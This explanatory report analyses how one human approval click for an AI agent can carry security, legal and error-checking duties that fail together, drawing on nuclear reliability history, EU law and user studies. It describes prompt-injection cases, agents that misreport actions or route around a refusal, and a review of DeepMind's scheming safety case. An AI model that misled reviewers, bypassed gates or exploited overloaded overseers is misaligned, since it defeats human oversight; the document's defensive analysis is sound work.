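# Common-cause failure when one human approval carries several safety functions

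## What are an approval step and a common-cause failure?

An approval step is a point where an automated system waits for a person to allow or refuse an action it has proposed. Companies that run AI agents (language-model programs that can send email, move files or spend money) put approval steps before actions that would be hard to undo. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more safeguards or protective functions because of one shared cause. Reliability engineers developed the concept largely for nuclear reactors in the 1970s. It matters for approval steps because a company often relies on one person's click for several kinds of protection. If that person is tired, misinformed or deceived, all of those protections can fail on the same request.

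### The customer file

Suppose a company's AI agent is preparing a mailing to existing customers. The agent asks to send a file of customer records to an outside contractor, who will print and post the letters. A message appears on one employee's screen with the names of the file and the contractor and a one-line explanation. The employee must click approve or refuse.

The company is counting on that click to settle three questions:

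- Is the request the product of an attack? Someone may have planted an instruction in an email or a web page that the agent read, so that the agent now asks to send the file to an address the attacker controls.
- Is the transfer lawful? A data-protection law, or the company's own promises to its customers, may forbid handing these records to this contractor for this purpose.
- Is it the right file, and the right recipient? The agent may have picked the full customer database when it needed only the mailing list, or a different contractor with a similar name.

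The employee can't infer the answer to one question from the answers to the others. A transfer can be lawful and have the correct file attached even though an attacker prompted it. It can also be illegal when no attacker was involved. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and only one warrants approval. The employee would also have to check a different source for each question: what the agent had been reading, the contract, and the contents of the file.

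A control is anything that can stop a harmful action, whether a person, a rule, a program or a physical barrier. The employee is a control, and so is a mail server that refuses to send attachments to unknown addresses. A control has one safety function for each kind of harm that people rely on it to prevent. The customer-file approval is one control with three safety functions: preventing a security breach, preventing a breach of law and catching a mistake.

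Using one approval for several safety functions is easy to confuse with redundancy, which means having two or more controls for the same function, so that the function survives if one of them fails. The customer-file approval has no redundancy, because each kind of harm is checked only once, and the same employee does all the checking. A company could list "security review, legal review, accuracy review" against this step and appear to have three layers of protection, but the legal review would not stop an attacker who asks for a lawful transfer.

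### Miss rates and independence

The miss rate of a control is the probability that it lets through an action it should have stopped. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the control has to work. The miss rate counts only harmful requests, so an employee with a miss rate of 0.1 approves ten out of every hundred harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then one request in ten thousand is both harmful and approved. The opposite error is a false block, in which a control stops an acceptable action. An employee who refused every request would have a miss rate of zero but would block every acceptable action. The same person can also have a different miss rate for each safety function. For example, they might be quick to notice a wrong file name but poor at spotting a breach of data-protection law.

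Suppose the company adds a second control against attacks, a program that inspects each request before the employee sees it, and its miss rate is also 0.1. The joint miss rate is the probability that both controls let the same harmful request through. If the controls fail independently, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one harmful request in a hundred.

The "if" matters a great deal here. Independence means that the failure of one control does not change the probability that the other fails. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the formal version. Write E₁ and E₂ for the events that the first and the second control fail. It is always true that

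Pr(E₁ and E₂) = Pr(E₁ given E₂) × Pr(E₂).

The right-hand side equals the product of the two miss rates only when Pr(E₁ given E₂) equals Pr(E₁). If the program misses half of the attacks that the employee misses, the joint miss rate is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, five times the rate for independent controls. If the program misses every attack that the employee misses, the joint miss rate is 0.1, and the second control stops no additional attacks. In both cases each control on its own still misses one attack in ten, so measuring the controls separately would not show whether their failures are independent.

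Rausand calls this positive dependence and treats it as the kind that usually matters. Negative dependence also occurs. For example, if two machines heat each other and one breaks down, the other runs cooler and is less likely to fail.

A larger example shows how wrong the multiplication can be. In *Dependent Failures*, Zio considers a system that works as long as any one of its components works, where each component fails with probability 0.2. If the failures are independent, a designer needs fourteen or fifteen components to bring the chance of total failure down to around one in ten billion, since 0.2 to the fifteenth power is about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Zio then connects all the components to one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵. The system now fails with at least that probability however many components it has. With fifteen components, that is about 300,000 times the earlier estimate.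 Beyond about eight components, adding more makes no practical difference. The power supply is far more reliable than any single component, but it limits the system's reliability because every component depends on it.

### Root cause and coupling factor

Rausand splits the shared cause of two controls failing together into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason an item failed, which someone would have to correct to keep the failure from recurring. The coupling factor is the reason several items failed instead of just one. It is a property they share that exposes them all to the same root cause.

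NUREG/CR-5485, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of two relief valves set wrongly because of one calibration procedure. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel passes a set value. Suppose the procedure gives too high a value. A technician who follows it correctly for both valves will set both too high, and in an emergency both will open too late. The root cause is the error in the procedure, and the coupling factor is that the plant used the same procedure for both valves. If the plant had set the second valve by a separately written procedure, the same error would have made only the first valve open late.

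Correcting the figure in the procedure removes one root cause, while separating the procedures breaks the coupling, which also helps against errors nobody has found yet. Diverse controls are used for the same reason. They work in different ways on different information so that they fail in different cases.

Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities. His list includes the same design, software, operating staff, procedures, interface, environment and location. The three checks in the customer-file approval share several of these. One member of staff makes all three on the same screen, within the same few seconds, and from the same line of explanation. If that line is false, all three checks rely on false information.

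The failures need not happen at the same time. Rausand gives the example of a rise in humidity in a room full of gas detectors. Each detector becomes more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish failures that a sudden shock causes at one moment from failures that increased stress causes over an interval. Both kinds can affect an approval step. A forged message from the finance director is a shock. An employee working through a long queue in the last hour of a shift is under increased stress, and may miss an attack on one request and an illegal transfer on another twenty minutes later.

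A shared cause can make some checks fail while others still work. An employee who wrongly believes the contractor is an old partner may overlook both the attack and the wrong address, but still notice that the file contains bank details the company never sends to anyone. Rausand calls this a partial failure. In a complete failure, every item in the group fails.

In a cascading failure, the first item to fail shifts its load onto its neighbours, which then become overloaded and fail too. For example, if one of two reviewers falls ill, the other's queue doubles, and they may start approving requests without reading them. It would instead be a common-cause failure if both reviewers approved a bad request because they had read the same false summary.

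Most definitions of common-cause failure require at least two things to fail, but one employee is only one control. The International Atomic Energy Agency's manual *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) defines it as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. By that standard, an employee who wrongly approves the customer file is a single failed part. Rausand also gives a wider definition, which he and Mary Ann Lundteigen proposed in 2007 for automatic safety systems in industry. It covers the loss of two or more safety functions through a shared cause, and the customer-file approval fits it. Zio's category of "shared-equipment" dependence describes the arrangement even more closely. In this category, parts of different systems draw on the same electrical supply, and the employee corresponds to that supply.

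The choice of label changes little in practice, as long as nobody treats the employee as three independent safeguards. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The employee's lapse is a shared event in this diagram, which means that it appears in several branches but the analyst must count it only once.

### Where the idea came from

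Engineers were studying failures of this kind in reactors by 1970. *The Common Mode Failure Study Discipline* (Jacobs, 1970) described an analysis of the protection system on a General Electric boiling water reactor. The analysts assumed one such failure at a time, traced how the plant would respond to an accident, and checked that it would end in an acceptable state. The usual term then was "common-mode failure", which Rausand and Lundteigen now class as one type of common-cause failure.

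Assigning probabilities to common-mode failures was harder. Gangloff (1975), writing from the reactor maker Westinghouse, reported in *Common mode failure analysis* that the standard methods handled random failures of single components well, but that the usual fault trees could not quantify common-mode failures. *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) introduced an early solution, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause and disable the whole group. Later authors date this work to either 1974 or 1975. Fleming's report for the company General Atomic is dated 1974, and the version in the proceedings of a modelling conference in Pittsburgh is dated April 1975.

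An accident between those two dates made the problem hard to ignore. On March 22, 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant were resealing a hole in a wall through which they had run extra cables. They held a candle flame to the temporary seal to check for air leaks and started a fire, according to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975). It burned for about seven and a half hours. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) records that the fire disabled all of the first reactor's emergency core cooling systems and many of the second's, and that only improvisation by the operators prevented damage to the reactors.

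American plants typically had two redundant sets of safety equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the fire. The fire damaged roughly 1,600 cables, of which 628 were safety-related. Lochbaum (2016) notes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that they included power and control cables for safety systems and their backups. The root cause was a flame next to a flammable seal. The coupling factor was location, because one fire could reach the cables for equipment that was supposed to fail separately.

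In October of the same year, the NRC published its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an attempt to estimate the public risk from accidents at American nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had led the work since the summer of 1972, with about sixty people and about $4 million. The study has an appendix on common-mode failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen name the study as the first guideline for modeling them.

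Zio describes how the study estimated the rate at which two controls both miss. The lower limit assumes that the controls are independent, and is the product of their miss rates. The upper limit assumes that they are as dependent as they can be, and is the smaller of the two miss rates. The study's estimate was the square root of the product of these limits. For two controls with miss rates of 0.1, the limits are 0.01 and 0.1 and the estimate is about 0.03. Zio notes that the formula has no proven theoretical basis. Using it does at least keep an analyst from quoting 0.01 without thinking about dependence. The study as a whole met fierce criticism, which the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* attributes to unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data and flawed calculations, among other faults.

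At the next Pittsburgh conference, in April 1976, Paul Rubel of Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked why so much attention to these failures had produced so few new ways of analysing them. In *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, Rubel (1976) split the probability of such a failure into three factors: that a shared weakness exists, that nobody finds and removes it in time, and that a real emergency sets it off. The second factor worried him because regular tests reveal an ordinary broken component, but finding a shared weakness depends more on luck. An employee who has learned the wrong rule about which contractors are cleared may apply it for months without anyone noticing the mistake. A company can look for such a weakness with a seeded test, which is a harmless but realistic bad request planted among real ones.

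Rubel reviewed about two dozen cases of common-mode failure and concluded that in most of them a fault tree would have done little to reveal the cause, which was usually fairly obvious to an engineer who looked. He also gave rough numbers for his three factors, which he called his own cursory judgment. In the Browns Ferry case, he put the chance that a serious emergency would turn the plant's weakness to cable fires into an actual failure of its safeguards at between 0.0001 and 0.5.

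## How does one approval come to carry security, legal and error-checking duties?

In the customer-file example, one employee can end up carrying three safety functions without anyone at the company having decided it. The security team may have read about planted instructions and asked for a human confirmation before any file leaves the company. The legal team, preparing for an audit, then records that confirmation as the point where a person authorises each disclosure. The agent's supplier warns that its software makes mistakes and that users should check its work, so the operations manager cites the same click as that check. Each team has covered its own risk, but the screen hasn't changed, and the employee may never have heard of two of the three duties.

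Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that policymakers, developers and the companies that deploy agents all ask for human oversight, whether to prevent harmful operations, to put ethical priorities into practice or to comply with the law. The overseer's job also developed from three older ones: preventing accidents in aviation, authorising consequential actions in the debate over autonomous weapons, and giving feedback that developers used for training in machine learning. The user of an agent can now do all three jobs with one click.

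### Nine roles for a human in the loop

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that a person might play in an algorithmic decision. The right-hand column applies each role to the customer file.

| Role | What the person is there to do | On the customer-file click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective | Catch errors, unusual situations and bias | Notice that the agent attached the whole database |
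| Resilience | Act as a fallback when the system fails | Halt the mailing if the agent behaves strangely |
| Justificatory | Supply reasons for the decision | Explain why this contractor may have the records |
| Dignitary | Respect the people whom the decision affects | Consider what the customers would object to |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Put a name in the approval log |
| Stand-in | Show that a human took part | Let the company tell an auditor that a person reviewed the transfer |
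| Friction | Slow the process down | Create a pause before an irreversible step |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Preserve the mailing clerk's post |
| Interface | Help other people deal with the system | Answer the contractor's questions about the file |

The security, legal and error-checking duties all need the corrective role, because the employee has to notice something wrong and refuse. Several of the other roles work even if the employee never refuses anything. The log records the employee's name whether or not they read the request, and an auditor can see that a person took part. A company can therefore get what it wants from the accountability and stand-in roles even when the employee misses nearly every attack.

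Some roles also conflict. An approval meant to add friction should be slow, while one that serves as an emergency fallback has to be quick. Holding reviewers accountable can make them worse at correcting errors, because people who expect blame may choose the answer that is easiest to defend. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

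A less obvious conflict is between explanation and responsibility. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models a human-machine system as a program that can pause and ask a person questions. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and stopping the program doesn't count as an output. An approve-or-refuse step therefore contains no real question, because the program has already settled what it will do and the person can only let it continue or halt it. The paper calls this "trivial monitoring", but accepts that the power to halt is still a crucial safety role.

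If the agent instead offered the employee a choice of three files and two contractors, the employee's choice would shape the result. More exchanges like this make it easier to see how the system reached its result, but harder to say whose decision it was. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable. An approval step is at one extreme, where the company can easily name a responsible person but that person has contributed least to the decision.

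Crootof and colleagues criticize regulators for often responding to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person, without asking which role that person should play or whether the combined system would work. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They do not argue for or against keeping people in the loop, but their first recommendation is to state the person's role. For the customer file, that would mean telling the employee that the click is supposed to stop attacks.

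### The legal duty

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime it covers relies on. Its examples include Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, though the two articles have different requirements.

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency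 to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every action in advance. A supervisor who watches a running system and can stop it might satisfy Article 14 in some settings, so an approval step is only one way to comply. However, the article gives the overseer a very broad job. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and in particular the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. The overseer's job therefore covers any kind of risk that the other measures leave.

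The Act requires more than one person's approval in one case, when a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition on a street camera, identifies someone. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can also lead to someone losing their liberty, if EU or national law treats a second verification as disproportionate. Requiring separate verification encourages independence but doesn't guarantee it, since two officers can compare the same blurred image on the same screen.

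Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and biometrics, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, listed in Annex I, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. Most systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

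Other parts of the Act do apply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the transparency rules in August 2026. Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026. An AI literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now they must take measures to support its development. A company that relies on an employee's judgment at an approval step has a weaker legal obligation to prepare that employee than it had a year ago.

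The Omnibus also defines "safety function" more narrowly than this report does. Its definition covers only systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, so stopping an unlawful transfer of records would not count.

Article 22 of the GDPR, already in force, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions and safeguards. A score that a computer passes to a human decision-maker can count as the automated decision if it largely determines the outcome.

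This gives companies a legal reason to add a person, because human involvement can take a decision outside the prohibition. But *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision is still "solely" automated if the person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Showing the reviewer one line of explanation on a screen would not meet that standard for a loan refusal.

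Article 22 may still change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection law. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports that an earlier draft among the member states had dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22.

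The customer file probably falls under neither article. A mailing is not normally a high-risk use, and sending a file to a printer involves no significant decision about a particular customer. The employee's legal question comes from the company's contracts and other data-protection rules. But a company that has built approval steps to satisfy Articles 14 and 22 in one department can easily reuse them in another and describe them in the same words.

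### The security duty

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads. In its 2025 list for language-model applications, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommended human approval of high-risk actions as one defence against prompt injection. It also recommended approval as a defence against "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. In both cases, OWASP recommended other measures too, such as limiting what the agent can access. OWASP's 2025 guide to threats against agents lists overwhelming the human reviewer as a separate attack.

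A company that adopts only the advice about approval gives the employee a harder job than the legal team does, because an attacker, unlike a contract, can adapt to avoid detection. The attacker can use a familiar contractor's name, give a plausible purpose, wait for a busy afternoon, and sometimes influence the explanation on the screen. The approval message shows only what the agent proposes to do, not what it has been reading.

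The confirmation also has to control whether the action happens. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the system remains able to act, from an effective gate, which connects the reviewer's decision to the point where the action happens. Suppose the employee refuses to let the agent email the customer file, but the agent can still upload it to a shared folder that the contractor can open. If it does, the log will show a successful refusal even though the file has been shared. Jarmak makes a related point about an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data. The possible damage depends on what the agent is able to do, and a warning in its instructions doesn't change that.

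### The error-checking duty

The makers of AI products assign the error-checking duty. Mitchell and colleagues note that commercial chatbot companies disclose that their systems can make mistakes and recommend that users check responses and important information. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "audit" outputs, "review" claims, "prevent" harm and "double-check" for mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe the mechanisms users would need to do this effectively as "virtually absent".

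These instructions made more sense for a chatbot. A user who asks for a summary can compare it with the original, and a bad summary has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent takes a series of steps and may make an error in one the user never sees. Mitchell and colleagues describe "tool hallucination", in which an agent invents a tool, gives a real tool the wrong settings or misreports what a tool returned. Choosing a contractor with a similar name would be an example of wrong settings. If the agent also describes the transfer incorrectly in the approval message, the employee approves a different action from the one the system performs.

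The legal models have a similar history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the oversight models it reviews were all designed for a classifier, a program that sorts or scores cases and hands the result to a person.

The person who asked for the work usually checks it as well. Mitchell and colleagues call this blurring the line between user and overseer. The employee in the example wants the letters to go out, and refusing the request would delay them. The paper proposes role separation, among other remedies, so that nobody oversees an output whose approval benefits them. Accountants have long applied a similar rule to payments. It is harder to apply to an agent that asks for permission forty times a day, because each request would need a second employee who understands the task.

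### Who carries the burden

Legal scholars raised the problem before companies widely used AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people could not perform the oversight expected of them, and that the policies lent legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He proposed institutional oversight instead, in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show that the proposed oversight works before relying on an official to correct it. Because the study predates wide use of agents and concerns government decisions such as benefits and sentencing, it is best read as history, though the policy habit it documented has continued.

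In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to agents. They write that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that the burden now falls almost entirely on users. An "approver" has to judge each request as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, follow a plan with many steps and remember what the agent has already done. The paper calls for developers to build interfaces that support this work, and for deployers to provide training, breaks and rotation. Its claim that the burden falls "almost entirely" on users is a judgment drawn from guidelines, product messages and other research, and nobody has measured how the work is divided.

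The person who gives the approval can also carry legal liability. Htin cites the 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin treats the driver as a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs blame for faults in the system's design. The case shows that when a company relies on one person to catch every fault, that person can be prosecuted for missing one, although the charge may have been fair here because the driver was inattentive.

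*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes governance specialists who similarly warn companies that human oversight is "not meant to be a catchall" for managing risk.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Leading AI developers also assume in their safety arguments that people will catch what goes wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case that took about four person-months.

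DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. The stealth requirement rested on the premise that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. If such oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under comparable oversight would need the same skill.

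The reviewers found little evidence for that premise beyond an analogy with employees, and they offered counter-examples in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In both cases a change passed through a privileged channel and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

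One of the review's three counter-arguments is titled "unjustified reliance on human oversight". The reviewers argue that DeepMind had not specified what the oversight consisted of in practice. They also find the comparison with employees weak, because AI systems act faster, work at larger scale and can produce more than people can realistically review. They add the problem of "common-mode correlation". A thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a thousand employees have different habits and blind spots. The copies' requests may also all go to the same few people for review.

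The "unjustified" verdict applies to the argument, since the review did not test DeepMind's human overseers or find that they had missed anything. The reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of the people who wrote the safety case. They had limited contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the document in a deployment decision or meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing a case explicit enough to criticise.

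DeepMind's safety framework assesses misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research separately. The reviewers also note that this leaves out risks that combine them, such as a person misusing a model that is itself misaligned. Companies miss combined risks in the same way whenever they list risks one at a time.

### Counting one approval three times

A risk register is a table in which an organisation lists each risk, the person or team responsible for it, and the controls that reduce it. Different teams usually write different rows. Here is how the customer file might appear, with a miss rate of 0.1 assumed throughout:

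| Risk | Owner | Control | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-14: a planted instruction sends customer records to an attacker | Security | Human confirmation of external transfers | 0.1 |
| R-27: the company discloses records unlawfully | Legal | Authorisation by a responsible employee | 0.1 |
| R-31: the agent sends the wrong file or picks the wrong recipient | Operations | User review before sending | 0.1 |

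Each row of the register could be accurate, but "human confirmation", "authorisation" and "user review" are three names for one click, and no column would show this. A manager who counts the controls on external transfers will find three. Htin describes a person who defers to a machine they are supposed to check as "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system". The description also fits this register, which further hides the single point of failure by listing it as three controls.

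The manager might wrongly multiply the three miss rates, as if the rows were redundant controls against one harm. The manager might also wrongly treat failures in the three rows as independent, and so underestimate the chance that a tired approver lets through a breach, an unlawful disclosure and a misdirected file in the same afternoon.

A better register gives the control its own entry and makes every row that depends on it refer to that entry:

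- **Control C-07:** one employee approves or refuses each external file transfer.
- **Relied on by:** R-14, R-27 and R-31.
- **What the employee sees:** the file name, the contractor's name and a one-line explanation written by the agent.
- **What the employee does not see:** what the agent has been reading, the contract and the contents of the file.
- **If the employee refuses:** the mail server blocks the email, but the agent can still upload to shared folders.
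- **Other controls that would still work if C-07 failed:** for R-14, the mail server's block on unknown addresses; for R-27 and R-31, none.
- **Last seeded test:** planted attacks in March; no test of unlawful transfers or wrong files.

The last line needs a separate result for each risk, because the employee's miss rate may differ from one to the next.

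## What can make all the checks in one approval fail together?

The table lists the most likely causes of a bad approval and shows which of the three checks on the customer file each cause would disable. The entries are inferences from the example, because researchers have mostly tested one kind of failure at a time.

| Cause | What happens | Which checks fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habitual clicking | The employee approves without reading | All three |
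| Overload or time pressure | The employee reads part of the message | All three, or those that depend on the unread part |
| Incomplete or misleading summary | The message omits or misstates a fact | Every check that depends on that fact |
| Deference to the agent | The employee assumes the agent is right | Usually the check for mistakes, sometimes all three |
| No authority to refuse | The employee sees a problem but can't act on it | All three, or only the kind of objection that others overrule |
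| Deliberate deception | Someone supplies false information to get an approval | Often all three |
| Missing legal knowledge | The employee doesn't know the rule | The legal check only |

### Habit and overload

People respond less to something that keeps recurring (habituation), and they miss more the longer they keep watch (vigilance decline). Approval steps make both more likely, because almost every request is acceptable and approving it is the quickest way back to work.

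Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission prompts from AI agents. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse.

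Usage records also support this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The 97% doesn't prove that people approve without checking, since most of those commands were probably safe. The difference between the two rates is stronger evidence, though a plan also gives a user more to disagree with. Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, also ran a test with 1,053 people. The share of dangerous commands they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

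Users who habitually approve requests can also change a setting so that they are no longer asked. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run the agent with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Requests covered by such a setting never appear, so all three checks fail on them however alert the user is.

An overloaded reviewer may still do some of the checks. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 32% said they check which file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. A hurried employee who reviewed the customer file request this way might notice the wrong file name but overlook the contractor's address.

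### What the message leaves out

An alert employee can approve a bad request because it omits the fact that would have changed their mind. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing a planted instruction and copies raw invoice rows into the report. It then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the agent is allowed to send files and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer could not tell from the request that an attack had occurred, that the transfer broke the user's restriction or that the file had the wrong contents.

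The researchers tested four versions of an approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged twelve requests, six of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved (of 120) | Acceptable requests refused (of 120) | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 66 (55.0%) | 10 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 12 | 23 seconds |
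| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 39 (32.5%) | 15 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 17 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The gain from linking the facts may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. With the better screens, reviewers took about twice as long and wrongly blocked more requests. Even with every relevant fact on the screen, they approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

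Errors in a task often begin well before its last step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace errors through 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. An approval request that describes only the final action would leave out where the error began and the evidence against it.

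A message can also be false. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One asked for garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the order, but the browser showed only two. In the customer-file message, a wrong number of records would mainly affect the check for mistakes, while a false description of the contractor could make all three checks fail.

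### Trust in the agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, so participants had to read the code or try their own examples to find it. They resolved 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

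A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of this effect is uncertain because the second result comes from only six people and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure. Detection also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may explain part of that rise.

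These defects were ordinary mistakes. An employee who trusts the agent to pick the right file might still ask whether the transfer is lawful, because they don't expect the agent to know the contract. But an employee who assumes the agent would never propose anything improper no longer makes any of the three checks.

Better displays may not fix this. In another test with twelve people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

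Supervision can still work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people on websites designed to manipulate their choices. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to be manipulated when supervising an agent, largely because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Similarly, the employee might confirm that the address belongs to the named contractor without asking whether the agent had named the right contractor.

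### Authority and deception

An employee who spots a problem has to be able to act on it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier work. The overseer must know enough about the system, have the power to change what it does, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Fatigue weakens self-control, and poor working conditions can reduce motivation.

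Noticing a problem doesn't help if the employee has no power to intervene. If a manager reverses every refusal that delays a mailing, the employee may recognise every bad request and still approve them all. A quiz on sample requests would then show a miss rate near zero, while the miss rate at work would be close to 1. An employee may also lack authority for only one safety function. For example, they may be free to send back a wrong file but not to question a contract that the legal team has signed.

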